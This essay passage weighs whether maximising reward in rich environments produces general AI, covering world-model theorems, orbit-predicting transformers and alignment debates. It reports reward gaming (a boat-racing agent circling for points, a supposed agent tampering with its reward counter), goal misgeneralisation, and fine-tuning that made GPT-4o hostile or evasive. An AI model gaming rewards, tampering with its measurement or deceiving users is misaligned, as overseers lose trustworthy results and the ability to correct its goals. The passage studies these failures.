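An environment may require an ability that no learner manages to acquire. To show that learners can acquire the abilities they need, Silver and colleagues point to AlphaZero, whose only reward was the result of the game. Earlier Go programmers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these together, and the same method produced a different set of skills when applied to chess. But Go is a very small environment, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee that learning would be fast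 enough in a large one. They present their argument as a conjecture and acknowledge that researchers could build environments in which learning fails.

David Silver has since committed his career to this conjecture. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton proposed agents that learn over months or years from the measured results of their actions, such as exam scores or a user's heart rate, instead of mainly from human text. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Silver had left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Such a company could run a much larger test of the conjecture than any in the published game studies, though his decision is not evidence that the conjecture is true.

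The most direct objection is that an agent can often earn a high reward with a narrow trick. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without ever finishing the race, and stronger optimisation would only have made it circle more efficiently.

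Supporters can answer that this game was too simple, and that a richer world would eventually force the boat out of its lagoon. That would sometimes happen, for example if a rival learned to block the lagoon. But a richer world also contains more loopholes, and the agent has no reason to abandon one while it keeps earning reward. The pebble collector might find it easier to tamper with the machine that counts pebbles than to found a company.

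Evolution, often cited as proof that a blind search for success can produce general intelligence, shows that this is possible but is weaker evidence of how likely it is. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask how likely it was, so we would find ourselves on such a planet even if evolution almost always failed to produce it. Octopuses and crows became fairly clever separately, which suggests that moderate intelligence is not a fluke, but our own kind of intelligence has appeared only once.

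### General skills or local rules

In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at DeepMind, distinguishes two ways for an AI system to become good at a task. Developers can train it on that task, or it can learn other tasks and generalise from them. He expects generalisation to be necessary for jobs such as running a company, because each attempt takes years and a system could not make millions of them. His main evidence is that humans evolved in an environment that rewarded finding food and getting along with others, but can now do mathematics and design spacecraft.

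This is impressive generalisation, although much of it depends on teaching. A child who grows up without schools or books won't discover calculus. Our ancestors may have mainly acquired language and an unusual ability to learn from other people. An environment based on pebbles or poker might not reward either.

The strongest mathematical support for general skills is a theorem about world models, which are internal models that can predict what an agent's actions will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works. They make these assumptions:

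- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The probabilities that govern the environment never change.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and every state can eventually lead to every other.
- The agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.
- For every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0.1, for example, does at least 90 per cent as well as a perfect one.

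The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes, but we don't know this figure. We ask the robot to push the door 100 times and to choose, with its first action, whether to aim for at most 20 openings or more than 20. The robot can't change how often the door opens, so a competent robot picks the likelier result, which is more than 20. If we change the number to 40, it picks "at most 40". If we try every number, its choice switches at about 30, from which we can infer that the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes.

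The same method works for any action in any state. If *P* is the true probability of a change and *P̂* the estimate we get from the agent's choices, then:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, *P* is 0.3. With δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth, and with 1,001 steps it is within about 0.02. Even an unreliable agent, with δ = 0.9, gives an estimate within 0.07 if it can handle goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that can handle long plans therefore needs accurate knowledge of the world, even if it often fails. An agent that cares only about the next moment doesn't need this knowledge, and Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to estimate the probabilities from its choices.

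They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The estimates were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Most games break some of the assumptions. Poker hides cards, good poker players choose at random, and an opponent who is still learning changes the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act at random and to environments with hidden information. The version for agents that act at random requires δ below one half. The paper also shows that the agent can be somewhat less general, because its choices between two sequences of steps are enough to reveal the probabilities. These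 results do not cover opponents who are still learning.

### Why the theorem does not give transfer

The theorem assumes that an agent can already achieve many goals and implies that it has a world model. The argument from rich environments needs an explanation of how an agent becomes that general. AlphaZero's only goal is to win. Nobody can ask it to finish with all its pawns on white squares, for example, so the theorem does not apply to it.

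The model also covers only the agent's own world. A robot that knows one door opens on 30 per cent of pushes can't work out from this how often doors in another building will open. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one to show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, if pressing a button always starts a lamp and a fan together, a robot that stays in that room can achieve any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other. If it moves to a room where the lamp is broken, it needs to know this to predict whether the button will still start the fan.

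Within a single world, however, the theorem supports the argument, because an accurate model can in principle serve any goal in that world, including goals the agent never practised. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how training on simple tasks produces unexpected abilities. They also doubt that social rivalry is needed to explain why such abilities evolved, because the tasks in their proof involve no other agents. But the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model, not that the agent can use it to plan.

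### Orbits without gravity

A model can predict what happens in a world almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The model then predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

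Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Anyone who knows the law can use it to predict orbits and to answer other questions, such as how strong the force is. The team therefore trained the transformer slightly further to predict forces, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. All were wrong, and three did not include distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

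Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the resulting board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned only as much about the board as predicting moves required. Networks that relied more on the true board did better on new questions, such as which player had more pieces, so this shortcut made transfer worse.

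These results don't contradict the theorem, because the networks predicted sequences and did not pursue goals. But Richens and colleagues define a world model as an accurate prediction of the next state, and the orbit network nearly meets that definition, except that it has no actions to consider. A world model of this kind may therefore be too shallow to support transfer. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose, and the properties relevant to winning a game may not be the ones a later task requires.

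In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed that the failure with orbits could be avoided, and traced part of it to the way the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, so the network had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this badly. Liu's team gave their network ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make it less sensitive to its own errors. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done.

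To get the network from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces, they also had to limit how many past positions it could use. With a long history, it could predict the rest of the ellipse without representing the force. It began to represent the force when it had only the latest positions, since under Newton's laws the last two are enough to work out the next one.

The subject matter was the same in both cases, and one restriction on memory determined which kind of rule the network learned. This weakens the idea that a rich environment and a strong reward are enough to produce general ability. The researchers also knew which law they wanted the network to learn. Someone who trains an agent on war games to develop general strategic skill has no equivalent of Newton's law to check against, and may not know which restrictions would help.

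### Old abilities and new goals

Even if an agent learns general skills, it must be able to change its goal to use them for something new, and a single reward may make this difficult. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward can produce knowledge, imitation and basic language, but they object to the assumption that the reward is a scalar (a single number).

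Part of their objection concerns trade-offs. Suppose an animal must choose once among three places. The first offers 10 units of food and no rest, the second no food and 10 units of rest, and the third 4 units of each. If its reward is a weighted sum, with weight *w* on food and 1 − *w* on rest, the places are worth 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the first two is always worth at least 5, so no value of *w* leads the animal to the balanced place, even if it needs both food and rest to survive.

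A designer could solve this problem with a different single number, such as the smaller of the two amounts, which makes the balanced place worth 4 and the others 0. Vamplew and colleagues note that some preferences can't be expressed as one number, for instance when any gain in safety outweighs any amount of money. Still, trade-offs alone don't seem to refute *Reward is enough*, since an agent might become very capable while pursuing an imperfect goal.

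Their point about changing goals is more damaging. An agent that receives only its total reward can't tell how much came from food and how much from rest. If rest suddenly matters more, it has to learn again by trial and error. An agent that receives the two numbers separately can keep learning about both and change its behaviour almost at once. A game in which the only reward is for winning or losing gives the least information of this kind. Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal partly answers this objection, because it would combine many measurements into a reward based on what the user asks for.

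Eric Drexler questions whether broad ability needs a goal-pursuing agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that companies could automate more and more work with specialised services for tasks such as translation, design, testing and the development of new services. Together these services could do nearly anything a general agent could, although no single system would have a lasting goal in the world. An AI industry with very wide abilities would therefore not be evidence for the argument from rich environments, though Drexler's account doesn't refute that argument.

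As Drexler expected, people mostly use language models as services that do one bounded task at a time. But a single model now translates, writes code and plays unfamiliar games, whereas he had emphasised many specialised systems.

That generality came largely from predicting text, which suggests a different explanation. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, compared intelligence to a cake in which learning from unlabelled data is most of the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry. On this view, human writing supplies general knowledge and habits of reasoning, and training on goals directs how they are used. This would explain why self-play helped base models most and why a Stratego program can't do anything else. It also fits the claim that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has.

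Silver and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, and that a system that learns only from people may be limited to what people already do. That is a good reason to think learning from text alone limits what a system can do, but it doesn't explain where the abilities within that limit come from. DeepMind's XLand agents are the best evidence that pursuing goals can produce some breadth of ability without text, but they showed it only within one family of simulated worlds.

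If LeCun is right, an agent trained from scratch in a far richer world than XLand would remain narrow by the standards of a language model, however long it trained, whereas if Silver is right, it should begin to learn unfamiliar kinds of task faster, including ones its designers had not planned for.

### Whether abilities outrun goals

If this argument is correct, training an AI system for a narrow strategic purpose could be dangerous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI system's abilities will probably generalise further than the goals its developers intended.

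Soares argues that acting in the world exposes an agent's false beliefs but not errors in its goals. An agent with a false belief about bridges will build one that falls down, and correcting the belief will help it build every later bridge, whatever the bridge is for. An agent with a slightly wrong goal gets no such correction, because it can pursue that goal just as competently as the right one. Soares also appeals to evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People went on to apply their abilities to medicine and engineering, and even used them to invent contraception. In a smaller example of the same pattern, the CoinRun agent kept jumping skilfully but ran past the coin.

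On this account, training an agent to win war games might make it broadly skilled at planning and persuasion but give it a goal that matches the intended one only inside the game. Vamplew and colleagues share some of this concern. They argue that building general AI around a single reward would pose an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour even if it worked, and they recommend using several explicit objectives instead.

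Critics reject both the analogy between evolution and AI training and the conclusion drawn from it. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes that set up a brain, which then did nearly all its learning during life. Developers, by contrast, train an AI system's behaviour directly. Pope also attributes the sudden growth in human abilities to culture, which let each generation keep what the last had learned. Language models already learn from that store of knowledge, so he sees no reason to expect them to repeat the jump.

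In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and that language models learn a lot about human values from text before they can do much. This is plausible for knowledge of values but less reassuring about motives, since a skilled con artist also understands what people value.

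The risk from a model's new abilities depends on how far they transfer. If poker training adds little to a model's skill at negotiation, it also adds little risk from that skill. But undesirable behaviour can spread to other domains even when no new ability does. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. Although this training had not made the model more capable, it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

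Their control experiment gives the critics some support. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the model wrote the same code but did not become hostile afterwards. The result seems to have depended on whether the training presented the behaviour as a betrayal or as a reasonable request. Bluffing is within the rules of a game, so we might hope that a model that learns to bluff there won't deceive people elsewhere. However, the model that practised hidden-role games became more evasive in ordinary dialogues, though the games may not have been the cause.
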